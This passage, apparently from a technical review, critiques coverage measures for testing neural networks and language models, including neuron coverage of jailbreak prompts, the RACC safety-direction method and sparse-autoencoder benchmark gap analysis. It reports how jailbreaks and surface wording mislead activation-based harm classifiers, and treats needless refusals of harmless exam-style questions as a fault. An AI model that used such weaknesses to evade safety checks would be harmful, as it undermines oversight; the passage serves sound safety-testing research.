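In the first matrix, the middle neuron is correlated with both outer neurons, which are not correlated with each other. In the second, only the outer neurons are correlated. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC is the same for both. A tester who saw only the score could not tell which properties of the prompts had occurred together.

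Kim and colleagues suggest the determinant as a better summary, since it reflects the volume of the cloud of points. It is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. It ranks the two exam suites correctly, giving 0 when harm and layout always go together and 1 when all four cells are full. But it can still fall when tests are added, since for a single neuron it is the variance. It is also always zero unless the suite has more tests than the layer has neurons, so a suite for a layer of 4,096 neurons needs at least 4,097 tests.

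### Which suite is better?

Yuan and colleagues had no independent measure of a test suite's quality, so they evaluated NLC by deciding in advance which suites were better and checking whether it scored them higher. Kim and colleagues object that this blurs the distinction between coverage, diversity and the ability to find faults. A suite of only adversarial images may find many faults but leave most ordinary behaviour untested, so it need not have higher coverage.

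They also argue that noisy copies of 100 images need not be less diverse than the full test set. The average distribution of neuron activations hardly differed between the two sets when they chose the 100 images at random or took one from each of 100 clusters, but it differed far more when all 100 came from a single cluster. This is weaker evidence of diversity than it seems, because any representative sample will have about the same average as the full set, and the 10,000 noisy copies still show only 100 scenes.

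NLC matched the assumed order less well on text. When Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on language models, NLC always gave the real texts the highest score, but in four of five cases it gave the larger set of altered copies a lower score than the smaller one. Neuron boundary coverage, which had done badly on images, matched the assumed order in all five.

Kim and colleagues' other counterexample uses seeded faults, which researchers plant on purpose, as Inozemtseva and Holmes did in their Java programs. A tool called DeepCrime seeds faults in neural networks by imitating common developer mistakes, such as badly chosen training settings, and produces a faulty version of the network for each mistake. A test suite detects a fault if its results distinguish the faulty network from the original.

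Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty networks for the small colour photos. They tested them with the original test set and with images containing adversarial alterations that don't change the network's answer. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such images were weaker. The altered images detected 46 faults and the original test set detected 44. This may be because the alterations push images closer to the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the network is more likely to change the answer.

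A difference of two faults is too small to show that the altered images are better. Kim and colleagues do not state how many altered images they used, whereas Yuan and colleagues used 1,000 against a test set of 10,000. The result still undermines the assumption that the altered images are clearly worse. In the original experiments, NLC gave such images at most a fifth of the test set's score, which Yuan and colleagues counted in NLC's favour.

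Kim and colleagues propose a better way to evaluate coverage measures. Researchers would build a series of test suites, each containing the one before it, and record how the score changes at each step. Adding tests can't reduce coverage, so a measure fails if its score ever falls, and this check doesn't require a debatable ranking of the suites. Researchers would then check the measure against real faults, or against seeded faults until a good collection of real ones exists.

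Researchers also need to control for the number of tests, for example by comparing the tests that raise coverage with an equal number of random tests, as Chen and colleagues did for ordinary programs. For a language model, a suitable seeded fault would be a known reaction to a cue missing from the grid, such as refusing anything laid out like an exam. A useful coverage measure should lead testers to try harmless exam questions sooner than random selection would.

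## Coverage along safety directions in language models

In most of the experiments so far, the faults were wrong labels. A chat model can also fail by helping with a request that it should refuse, and jailbreaks are prompts worded to cause this failure. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) used jailbreaks to test whether the older neuron measures still work on language models. A later method, RACC, counts a small set of directions instead of neurons.

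### Neuron coverage of jailbreaks

Zhou and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary requests and added 500 prompts of a single kind: paraphrases of the ordinary requests, plainly worded harmful requests, or jailbreaks. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it began to answer. The table shows how much the added prompts raised neuron coverage in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens:

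| Model | Paraphrases | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.2% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Pythia-12B | 4.8% | 7.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| Average | 3.16% | 6.23% | 15.23% |

The number of prompts does not explain the difference. When Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 of the ordinary requests with jailbreaks, keeping the suite the same size, neuron coverage still rose by 10.7% on average. The difference was much smaller in the layers that process each token separately, where adding jailbreaks raised coverage by only 3%. It also shrank in the larger models as they generated more of their answer.

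One criterion counts the different patterns formed by the most active neuron in each layer. In the attention layers, it did not distinguish paraphrases from jailbreaks. Nearly every prompt produced a new pattern, so the score depended almost entirely on the number of prompts, and adding 500 of either kind raised it by 33%.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that activations contain enough information to separate the two groups. They trained a small classifier on 2,500 ordinary requests and 2,500 jailbreaks, using only the number of active neurons in each attention layer as input (12 numbers for OPT-125M). Its accuracy averaged 93.61% across three models and six collections of prompts, while no other detector they tried averaged more than 77% on any model. It was less reliable on unfamiliar material. With Pythia-12B, it misclassified 18% of the questions in TruthfulQA as jailbreaks, though these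 were ordinary questions. TruthfulQA was not in its training data.

It is less clear what the classifier and the coverage scores respond to. OPT-125M and Pythia-12B had no safety training, so jailbreaks had no trained refusals to bypass, yet Pythia-12B showed the largest increase. Zhou and colleagues concede that in such models the gap between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests may come from the jailbreaks' unusual templates and instructions, or from more varied answers. Harmless prompts in equally unusual forms would have been a useful control.

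Ren and colleagues controlled for novelty by comparing altered texts that caused errors with altered texts that did not, though only on ordinary language tasks. In decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, the texts that caused errors raised neuron boundary coverage by 22.1 percentage points, and the others raised it by 21.6, so nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 separated the groups better, with increases of 4.1 and 1.9 points, but the texts that caused no errors still raised it almost half as much as those that did.

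Telling two known groups apart also differs from judging whether a suite is complete. With the jailbreaks included, neuron coverage of Llama-2's attention layers rose from 51% to about 61%. Nobody knows which prompts would activate the remaining neurons, whether any prompt could, or whether those neurons have anything to do with safety. The experiment also did not vary how many kinds of harm the jailbreaks involved, so it cannot show that a suite testing more kinds of harm would score higher.

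### From neurons to 64 directions

Neuron measures require a lot of storage at this scale. The activations for 8,000 prompts took up 5.2 terabytes, and Zhou and colleagues had to leave out every criterion that needs each neuron's activation range on the training data. Neuron measures also give equal weight to a neuron that responds to weapons and one that responds to French grammar.

RACC (representation-aware coverage criteria) is a 2026 method intended to solve both problems. It starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts from a safety benchmark, spread evenly over the benchmark's categories of harm. It records the model's activations on these prompts in four middle layers (15 to 18 out of 32), then applies principal component analysis (PCA) in each layer. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining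 variation, and so on. RACC keeps the first 64 directions and treats each one as a safety concept.

All the calibration prompts are harmful, so the directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, which may not be how they differ from harmless ones.

To score a test suite, RACC projects each prompt's activation onto the 64 directions. Let *D* be the set of directions and *f_j(x)* the strength of direction *j* on prompt *x*. Individual coverage is the share of directions whose strength passes a threshold ε on at least one test:

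$$\text{Individual}(T) = \frac{|\{j \in D : f_j(x) > \varepsilon \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|D|}$$

Pairwise coverage is the share of pairs of directions that pass a second threshold, δ, together on the same test:

$$\text{Pairwise}(T) = \frac{|\{(i,j) : i < j,\; f_i(x) > \delta \text{ and } f_j(x) > \delta \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{\binom{|D|}{2}}$$

The developers set ε to 5 and δ to 2.5. Here is a case with three directions and two tests:

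| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Test B | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Directions 1 and 2 each exceed 5 on at least one test, so individual coverage is 2/3. Test A covers the pair of directions 1 and 2, and test B covers the pair of directions 2 and 3. No test has both directions 1 and 3 above 2.5, so pairwise coverage is also 2/3. With 64 directions, there are 2,016 pairs.

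RACC has four other criteria, most of them adapted from the neuron measures:

- Top-*k* coverage is the share of directions that are among the two strongest on at least one test.
- Intensity coverage divides the range of each direction into ten sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
- Cluster coverage sorts the calibration prompts into 32 groups with similar projections and counts the groups to which at least one test is closest.
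- Boundary coverage counts the groups that have at least one test far from their centre. It is meant to detect prompts that fall between the known kinds of harm.

Once the directions, thresholds and groups are fixed, all six scores meet the basic requirements for coverage that NLC failed.

Pairwise coverage is less demanding than a covering array, which also requires tests where one factor is present and the other is absent. In the exam example, even if one direction represented harm and another represented layout, the harmful exam questions would cover the pair, so pairwise coverage would not reveal the gap.

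### Controlled test suites

The developers decided in advance how a good measure should behave, much as Yuan and colleagues had done for NLC. Paraphrases and harmless prompts should add almost no coverage to a suite of harmful prompts, and successful jailbreaks should add more than an equal number of new but plainly worded harmful prompts.

They tested this on three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5) and two benchmarks. SorryBench has more than 400 harmful prompts in 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic has thousands in 10 categories. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The table gives the average change in RACC's six criteria and in five neuron-level criteria, including neuron coverage and NLC:

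| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Paraphrases | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |

The measures differ most clearly in the row for harmless prompts, which raised the neuron measures more than any other addition did but hardly changed RACC. The same was true of a larger, 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. Harmless prompts raised its RACC by 0.14% on SorryBench and 1.27% on ORBench, and its neuron measures by 29.35% and 14.22%, respectively.

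The figures for the neuron measures make the changes look larger than they were, because they average percentage changes from very different starting points. Neuron coverage was already at least 99% and barely changed. Top-*k* neuron coverage started at about 5% on ORBench, so a rise to about 9% counted as an increase of 83%.

Whether the neuron measures were wrong also depends on the definition of coverage. Everyday instructions probably do activate parts of a model that harmful prompts do not, and a measure of the whole model should include those parts. RACC's developers call everyday instructions invalid because they want to measure only how well a suite covers harmful requests.

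The results for paraphrases are weaker. On ORBench, paraphrases raised RACC by more than half as much as new harmful prompts did, though the developers expected almost no change. By the top-*k* criterion, paraphrases raised coverage slightly more than the new harmful prompts did (15.36% against 15.19%).

Individual and pairwise coverage had almost no room to rise on Qwen. Before any prompts were added, they were 99% and 100% on SorryBench, and both were 100% on ORBench. They therefore passed the tests with paraphrases and harmless prompts automatically, but on ORBench they could not rise when jailbreaks were added. With the same thresholds, Vicuna and Llama-2 scored between 32% and 57%. A fixed threshold evidently does not suit every model, as Usman and colleagues had found for neuron coverage. RACC has a variant that sets the thresholds from the calibration prompts, but its developers report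 results for Vicuna, where the scores had not reached their maximum.

The evidence that jailbreaks raise RACC's coverage more than new harmful prompts do is also mixed. They did so on average, but on Vicuna with SorryBench the two increases were practically equal (7.63% and 7.62%). The developers also tested each of the six criteria at three different settings on Vicuna, with both benchmarks, to check that their choice of settings did not matter. Jailbreaks added more than new harmful prompts in only 4 of these 36 comparisons and less in 29, with 3 ties, although the developers write that jailbreaks consistently added more to the individual criteria.

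Two of the ties, one on each benchmark, arose when the top-*k* criterion counted only the single strongest direction. Every suite scored 1/64 because, within each benchmark, the same direction was the strongest on every prompt, harmful or harmless. At least one of the 64 supposed safety concepts therefore seems to reflect something that all prompts have in common.

### Choosing which tests to run

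A coverage measure can be useful for choosing tests even if its absolute value means little, as code coverage was for Chen and colleagues. The developers tried this with a pool of prompts, half of them new harmful prompts and the rest paraphrases or harmless instructions. They divided the pool into batches and ranked them by how much each would add to the coverage of an existing suite.

When the developers ranked prompts on SorryBench by the average of RACC's criteria, 70% of the top half were new harmful prompts, compared with 25.3% when they used the neuron measures. On ORBench, the figures were 67.1% and 37.6%. Random choice would give about 50%, so the neuron measures did much worse than chance.

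Such a bad result means that the neuron measures did contain information about which prompts were useful. If the top half of their SorryBench ranking held 25.3% new harmful prompts, the bottom half held 74.7%. A tester who reversed the ranking would have matched the best group of RACC's criteria, which also reached 74.7%. On ORBench, the reversed ranking would have reached 62.4%, somewhat below RACC. This task therefore measures the difference between benchmark prompts and everyday instructions more than it measures how finely RACC can judge a suite.

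A second task used a pool of attempted jailbreaks, 70% of which had failed. After half of the batches, ranking by RACC had yielded, on average over the three models, 110 successful jailbreaks in 37 of SorryBench's 44 categories, compared with 89 in 33 categories for the neuron measures. This is a practical gain for a tester who can run only some of the available attacks.

Higher scores for successful jailbreaks are a weaker argument for RACC as a measure of coverage. Kim and colleagues objected that the experiments on NLC confused coverage with the ability to find faults, and requiring successful jailbreaks to score higher creates the same confusion. Suppose developers retrain a model to resist every jailbreak in a suite. The suite still tests the same requests in the same forms, but none of its jailbreaks succeed anymore. Under this requirement, the suite should now score lower, although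 only the model has changed. A complete suite should also include failed attacks, because they show where the model's refusals hold.

### A list of harms inside the model

The developers also checked whether RACC responds to the variety of harms in a suite. They made suites of equal size, with 100 prompts each, from two, five or all ten of ORBench's categories. Compared with the two-category suites, RACC's average score was 21.01% higher with five categories and 52.23% higher with ten. The average of the neuron measures fell by 3.93% and then rose by 1.12%.

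This is RACC's best result, but the calibration prompts came in equal numbers from the same ten categories, about ten from each. PCA finds the directions along which those prompts differ most, and many of these will separate the categories. A score based on these directions should rise as a suite fills in the categories. RACC therefore measures how well a suite covers a list of harms that people drew up, just as they draw up a scenario grid.

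RACC adds two things to a grid. With 100 labelled prompts, it can score any number of unlabelled ones, and it can find groups of prompts that span the official labels. For example, the prompts with the highest values on Vicuna's first direction are requests for help with spreading fake news and manipulating online reviews. Both involve deception, but ORBench classifies one as "harmful" and the other as "unethical".

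In another experiment, the developers divided the ten categories into five pairs and calibrated RACC on one pair at a time. They then scored suites of 100 harmful prompts, with each suite covering two categories. Suites with only one category in the calibration set scored 10.13% lower on average than suites with both, and suites with neither scored 25.10% lower. The developers present this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts they calibrated it on.

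A suite that thoroughly tests a kind of harm missing from the calibration set will tend to get a low score, but so will a suite that repeats a few familiar requests in different words. On ORBench, replacing some of the harmful prompts with paraphrases lowered RACC by 8.34%. A tester therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a low result comes from a new subject or a poor suite, and one who uses the score to choose prompts may discard those about the new subject.

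High coverage also does not prove that a suite includes prompts about every harm in the calibration set. Suites that shared no category with the calibration set still kept about three quarters of the score, so the directions are not specific to those harms. Some of this generality may be useful, for instance if a direction for deception also responds to a new kind of fraud. Some directions may also represent properties that have little to do with harm.

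### Directions for wording

Wording is the most likely of these properties. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers trained to recognise harmful prompts from a model's activations. (One of RACC's developers co-led the study.) The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training, but recognised at most 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections. They did badly whether they used the first, middle or last layer.

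To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers recognised only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the original pattern, accuracy in the main comparison rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had evidently learned the form of the requests as well as, or instead of, their harmfulness.

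Wang and colleagues also used PCA to plot the activations. The harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites lay close together, while prompts from other collections formed separate groups. This is the evidence most relevant to RACC, which uses PCA to choose its directions. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and in these plots those directions reflected wording and source more than harm. When asked directly, the models correctly classified at least 96% of requests as harmful or harmless, so the network contains this information, but the leading PCA directions don't necessarily capture it.

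RACC's examples are consistent with this explanation. Its developers give each of five directions a label, such as violence or sexual content, and show two typical prompts for each. Both violence prompts have the form "How to make a ... at home?", and both sexual content prompts begin "Explain the concept of". These directions could represent the subject, the sentence pattern or a mixture. Ten examples are too few to show which, but Shaib and colleagues' experiments with sentence patterns give a reason to check.

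The developers also looked for the prompt that raised each criterion most on Vicuna. For pairwise coverage, it was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers. This question activated 24 directions above the threshold, covering 276 of the 2,016 pairs (14%). It is harmless, although ORBench lists it as toxic. It may have scored well because it mentions hackers. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their classifiers, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process.

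Unlike these classifiers, RACC does not try to decide whether a prompt is harmful. Its low scores for Alpaca's instructions show that not all text raises coverage. But those instructions differ from the harmful prompts in both subject and wording, so the experiment cannot show which difference explains the low scores. Harmless rewrites like those of Wang and colleagues would be a stricter control. If they raised coverage as much as the harmful originals, the directions would mainly measure wording.

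### Cues that the directions leave out

RACC can therefore mislabel a spurious cue as a safety concept, but only if the cue varies within the calibration set. PCA cannot find a direction for exam layout if none of the 100 prompts looks like an exam, or if all of them do. The model may still react strongly to the layout, but RACC measures that reaction only to the extent that it changes the activation along any of the 64 directions.

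RACC deliberately ignores the rest to avoid giving credit for irrelevant prompts. But a cue that nobody listed looks irrelevant at first. In the exam example, the suite lacks harmful chats and harmless exam questions. The harmful chats might raise RACC's score if they activated new directions. The harmless exam questions should add nothing to the score, although they are the ones that would show whether the model refuses to help with chemistry worksheets. If a tester replaced some harmful prompts with them, the score would probably fall, as it did by 4.90% on SorryBench and 9.57% on ORBench when the developers replaced harmful prompts with harmless ones.

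RACC's developers could reply that the calibration set is meant to define what is being tested. A tester interested in fraud would calibrate on fraud, and one interested in needless refusals would include harmless requests that a model might refuse. The developers acknowledge that RACC inherits any gaps in the benchmark's categories, and suggest extending it to new kinds of harm. On Vicuna, 20 calibration prompts gave mostly the expected results, though 10 did not, so a small calibration set seems to be enough.

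This is a reasonable defence of RACC as a measure based on a specification, like a list of the museum's price rules. But the main reason for looking inside the model was to find what the list leaves out, and the defence gives that up. A tester who added exam questions to the calibration set might get a direction for layout, but would first have to suspect that layout matters.

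## Sparse-autoencoder features as a map of what benchmarks miss

RACC measures coverage of what its 100 calibration prompts contain. A feature dictionary does not depend on a list of harms, because researchers train the sparse autoencoder on the model's activations over a large, mixed collection of text. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) used such dictionaries to examine benchmarks, which are published test suites with fixed scoring rules. With their method, Competency Gaps, they look for features that a benchmark hardly activates and features that tend to be active when the model gets a question wrong.

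### Three scores on a tiny benchmark

The method starts with an activation score for every feature on every question. If question *i* has *n_i* tokens and *a_j(t)* is the activation of feature *j* on token *t*, the score is the average over the question:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} a_j(t)$$

A feature's coverage in a benchmark is its total activation divided by the average total over all features in the dictionary *F*:

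$$\text{Coverage}(j) = \frac{\sum_i s_{ij}}{\frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{k \in F} \sum_i s_{ik}}$$

Its performance score is the model's average result, weighted by how strongly each question activates the feature. If *m_i* is the result on question *i*, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right), then

$$\text{Performance}(j) = \frac{\sum_i m_i \, s_{ij}}{\sum_i s_{ij}}$$

Here is an invented benchmark with three questions and a dictionary of three features:

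| | Arithmetic | Dates | Refusing | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total activation | 6 | 3 | 0 | |
| Coverage | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Performance | 67% | 33% | Undefined | |

The arithmetic feature's activations on the four tokens of question 2 are 0, 5, 3 and 0, which average to a score of 2. Its total is 6 and the three totals average 3, so its coverage is 6/3, or 2. Of its 6 points, 4 come from a question that the model answered correctly, so its performance is 67%. The refusing feature has no performance score because no question activates it.

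Bohacek and colleagues combine several benchmarks by averaging each feature's scores across them, giving each benchmark equal weight whatever its size. They call a feature missing if its coverage is below a cut-off just above zero. Of the remaining features, they call the tenth with the lowest coverage under-represented and the tenth with the highest coverage over-represented. A feature is a "model gap" if its performance score is practically zero.

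Now suppose a developer notices that refusing is missing and adds a fourth question that activates only that feature, with a score of 3. The totals change from 6, 3, 0 to 6, 3, 3, and their average rises from 3 to 4. Coverage of arithmetic falls from 2 to 1.5 and coverage of dates from 1 to 0.75, although the benchmark still contains all its original questions. Like NLC, the score breaks the requirement that adding tests should never lower coverage.

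The coverage scores within a benchmark always average 1, so a developer can't raise all of them at once. They measure how coverage is balanced across features, so copying every question ten times would leave them unchanged. Adding questions about other things can also turn a feature just above the cut-off into a "missing" one. Counting the features that are active on at least one question would avoid this problem.

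Averaging over tokens also dilutes short cues, as it did in Ren and colleagues' experiments with NLC, so one telling phrase in a long agent scenario would hardly affect the score.

### What ten benchmarks left out

Bohacek and colleagues revised their study in June 2026 to cover five open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had retrained for reasoning. They used ten main benchmarks. They also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which features were relevant to each benchmark, meaning that the feature could plausibly help or hurt accuracy. The table shows the results for two of the dictionaries:

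| Benchmark | What it tests | Relevant features, Llama | Relevant features, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Summaries that stay true to a text | 34.5% | 44.3% |
| AGIEval | Exams written for people | 33.0% | 48.0% |
| Natural Questions | Questions typed into a search engine | 30.7% | 53.1% |
| SocialIQA | Everyday social situations | 20.9% | 22.6% |
| LogicBench | Logical inference | 17.4% | 19.0% |
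| BBQ | Stereotypes in answers | 14.2% | 19.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 11.9% | 15.1% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 4.9% | 8.2% |

The most detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B. A few features dominated the ten benchmarks, while most had low coverage. The ten features with the highest coverage included one for the start of a new conversation or topic and one for English football, especially Manchester teams. The ten with the lowest included "The assistant should maintain professional boundaries when asked to roleplay" and "References to user messages or inputs in meta-discussion".

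The whole suite missed 314 features, or about 1%. These included one for the assistant explaining its limitations and one for it explaining why it needs more information. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that common benchmarks neglect refusals, role boundaries and the assistant's discussion of itself.

This describes the suite reasonably well, but a person could have reached much the same conclusion from the table above, since none of the ten benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The method may also exaggerate the gap. Bohacek and colleagues calculated the scores for these benchmarks from the questions alone, and a feature for an assistant explaining itself may be active mainly while the model writes its answer. They included the answers when they analysed Chatbot Arena, where people compare the responses of two chatbots, and a feature for rejecting inappropriate requests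 was still among the least covered. The choice of text therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Individual benchmarks missed far more features than the suite as a whole, and every one except Vectara missed at least 30%. These counts include features that are irrelevant to what a benchmark tests. Gemini judged about 95% of the features irrelevant to WinoGrande, for example, which tests pronouns and doesn't need to activate features for cookery or tax law. The share of relevant features that each benchmark misses would be more useful, and others can calculate it from the relevance labels that Bohacek and colleagues published.

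The number of features a benchmark misses also depends on how many prompts it has and which layer the autoencoder was trained on. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured the share of features in several dictionaries that were active at least once. For some dictionaries of a model's first layer, roughly 8,000 to 16,000 prompts activated more than 99% of the features. Dictionaries of deeper layers had lower coverage with similar numbers of prompts. Llama's dictionary comes from layer 19, so a small benchmark may miss many features even if it covers varied subjects.

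The most convincing gaps are those that Bohacek and colleagues checked against the benchmark questions. In SWE-Bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software, features for compilation and computer security had low coverage, and none of the twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the researchers looked for pairs of features that almost never occurred together, such as "Cuba" with "invasions or military conflict", and historical events with the Middle East. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that MMLU has no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring.

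The MMLU example applies pairwise coverage to a feature dictionary, and people could check the result because they recognised what the missing pairs might mean. The Qwen3-4B dictionary in this example has more than 12 billion pairs, most of them meaningless, so the hard part is choosing which to examine.

A missing feature also does not prove that the suite lacks the subject named in the feature's label. For the DeepSeek model, the features missing from the whole suite included one labelled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", although the suite contains both MATH and GSM8K. Perhaps other features responded to the mathematics, or the label was too broad for what the feature detects.

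### Human categories at the last step

In a plain-language summary of *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek and colleagues describe their method as an alternative to relying on people to guess what to check. The method produces scores without a human-written list of what to check. Because there are tens of thousands of scores, too many for anyone to read, the researchers asked a language model to pick out the important gaps.

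For gaps in the whole suite, the filter was meant to select features critical for evaluating language models. Its prompt gave examples of what these might concern: safety (such as toxic language and bias), performance (such as mathematics and coding) and "metacognition", described as including the ability to reject responses and reason about instructions. A filter with this prompt will naturally return gaps about refusals and instructions. The finding does not depend only on the filter, since similar features appear at the bottom of the coverage ranking, but the prompt does reintroduce the familiar categories of a scenario grid at the last step.

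The filter could easily discard a spurious cue. If the dictionary had a feature for numbered questions with a line for marks, for example, the filter would probably drop it as unimportant for safety. The relevance judgements in the table use a broader criterion, which includes any feature that might plausibly affect accuracy. But the judge has only the feature's label and a description of the benchmark, so it would have to guess that layout matters.

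The scores would not reveal the gap in the made-up exam test either. The harmful requests activate the layout feature, and every active feature has a performance score of 100% because the model makes no mistakes.

A more concrete obstacle for safety tests is that Goodfire, the company that made the Llama dictionary, says it removed toxic features before publishing it. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) puts the reduction at about 30% for Llama 3.1 8B, including dead features, which never become active. This is consistent with the study, in which 45,199 of an original 65,536 features received relevance judgements. Most of the harmful features in Goodfire's smaller models related to graphic descriptions of criminal content. If a benchmark contained many prompts about violent crime, some of the features that responded to them would be missing from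 the dictionary, and the coverage score would not count them. Safety researchers can ask Goodfire for the missing features.

Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find gaps only for concepts in the autoencoder's dictionary. The method also inherits the instability of sparse autoencoders, which can learn different features when retrained.

### Low scores and hard questions

The performance scores seemed to show a bias towards pleasing the user. Llama's highest-scoring features included "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best" and several about programming. Its lowest-scoring features included "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests" and one about maintaining professional boundaries. It also scored poorly on features for time, palindromes and addition, which matched weaknesses other researchers had reported.

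The refusal feature's score averages Llama's results on questions about facts, mathematics, logic, social situations and stereotypes. A low score means that the model tended to answer wrongly when that feature was active, whether or not the question called for a refusal. It does not show that Llama is bad at refusing. Other feature labels also need careful interpretation. One low-scoring feature was about adjusting the contrast of images, although Llama 3.1 8B can only process text. The feature responded to things like Photoshop scripts and image-editing tutorials.

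The score also doesn't separate content from difficulty. In the invented benchmark, question 2 counts against both arithmetic and dates, though the model may have failed because of only one of them, or because the question was long and badly worded. In the real scores, one of Llama's lowest-scoring features responds to the notation for differentiation. Llama may be particularly weak at differentiation, or calculus may appear in harder questions. A tester could separate these explanations by comparing questions of equal difficulty.

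Rare features are likely to get extreme scores by chance. If a model answers half of all questions correctly and a feature is active on only three questions, there is a one in eight chance that the model gets all three wrong. Bohacek and colleagues report more than 8,000 model gaps for Llama. When they chose examples for Mistral, Qwen and the DeepSeek model, they used only features active in at least five benchmarks and on at least 50 questions, which is a sensible precaution.

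They also tested Qwen3-4B on a logic question about two people, because it had done badly on questions that activated a feature labelled "Foreign languages, names". They ran the question ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly eight times without the names and three times with them.

Names are irrelevant to the logic of the question, and a grid for testing logic might well omit them, so this is a plausible example of a feature leading testers to a spurious cue, but the evidence is weak. With ten runs per version, a difference this large would occur about 7% of the time even if the names had no effect. The experiment also used only one question and had no version with familiar English names, so it cannot show whether foreign names caused the errors or any names would have.

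### How stable are the scores?

Bohacek and colleagues repeated the whole Llama analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions in every benchmark. The standard deviation was 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage, so the results do not depend on a handful of questions. But the samples overlapped heavily, so this test cannot show whether the results would hold for new questions from another source. The coverage deviation is also tiny compared with the average coverage of 1, but larger relative to the scores of most features, which are far below that average.

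In the removal test, removing the 100 questions most strongly associated with the 100 best-performing features lowered Llama's median performance score by 0.6% on average. Doing the same for the 100 worst features raised it by 1.3%. The paper takes this as evidence that the features capture meaningful differences, since less than 1% of the data had been removed.

The definition of the performance score almost guarantees the direction of these changes. A feature scores high when the model answers its questions correctly, so removing those questions mostly removes correct answers. A better control would remove an equal number of correctly answered questions at random, and if the median fell just as much, the features would have added nothing.

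The comparison with Gemma 2 2B and its own dictionary is more informative. The two models' scores had similar distributions and medians. In both models, features about law and programming performed among the best, and features about numbers and time among the worst. However, Bohacek and colleagues illustrate the agreement with a few matching pairs from dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 features, and do not count the features that had no match.

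It is unclear whether the main finding about refusals holds for Gemma. The reported examples of features missing from the suite for Gemma concern repeated characters, programming, academic references and uncertainty, and none concerns an assistant's role. One likely reason for the difference is that Goodfire trained Llama's autoencoder on chatbot conversations, so many of its features describe what an assistant does. The gaps a tester finds may therefore depend on the text used to train the autoencoder.

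### Comparison with garak and AutoDetect

Other tools look for weaknesses by writing new prompts and grading the answers. garak probes a model for vulnerabilities, such as failing to reject false claims or getting stuck in repetition. In AutoDetect, one language model plans the tests, a second writes questions and adapts them to the tested model's mistakes, and a third grades the answers. Its 116 categories cover mathematics, coding and following instructions.

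Bohacek and colleagues used Gemini to match each tool's categories to features, then checked whether Competency Gaps flagged the same categories as weak. They compared 11 of garak's 33 categories and left out those that test jailbreaks. The results were as follows:

| Tool and model | Categories the tool flagged | Of these, flagged by Competency Gaps | Other categories flagged by Competency Gaps |
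|---|---|---|---|
| garak, Llama | 3 of 11 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 8 |
| garak, Gemma | 9 of 11 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 2 |
| AutoDetect, Llama | 43 of 116 | 42 of 43 | 73 of 73 |
| AutoDetect, Gemma | 43 of 116 | 43 of 43 | 73 of 73 |

On Llama, Competency Gaps flagged 115 of AutoDetect's 116 categories, and the one it left out was a category AutoDetect had found to be weak. On Gemma, it flagged every category of both tools. Bohacek and colleagues present the third column as successful recovery of known weaknesses and the last column as additional discoveries, but a method that flags every category will recover all the known weaknesses whether or not it can distinguish weak categories from strong ones.

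The matching procedure makes this outcome likely. A category could count as weak even if only some of its matched features were model gaps. If 8,000 of Llama's 45,199 features are gaps and a category has five matched features, random matching would give it at least one gap 62% of the time. With 20 matched features, it would do so 98% of the time. A fair comparison would first limit Competency Gaps to flagging the same number of categories as the other tool.

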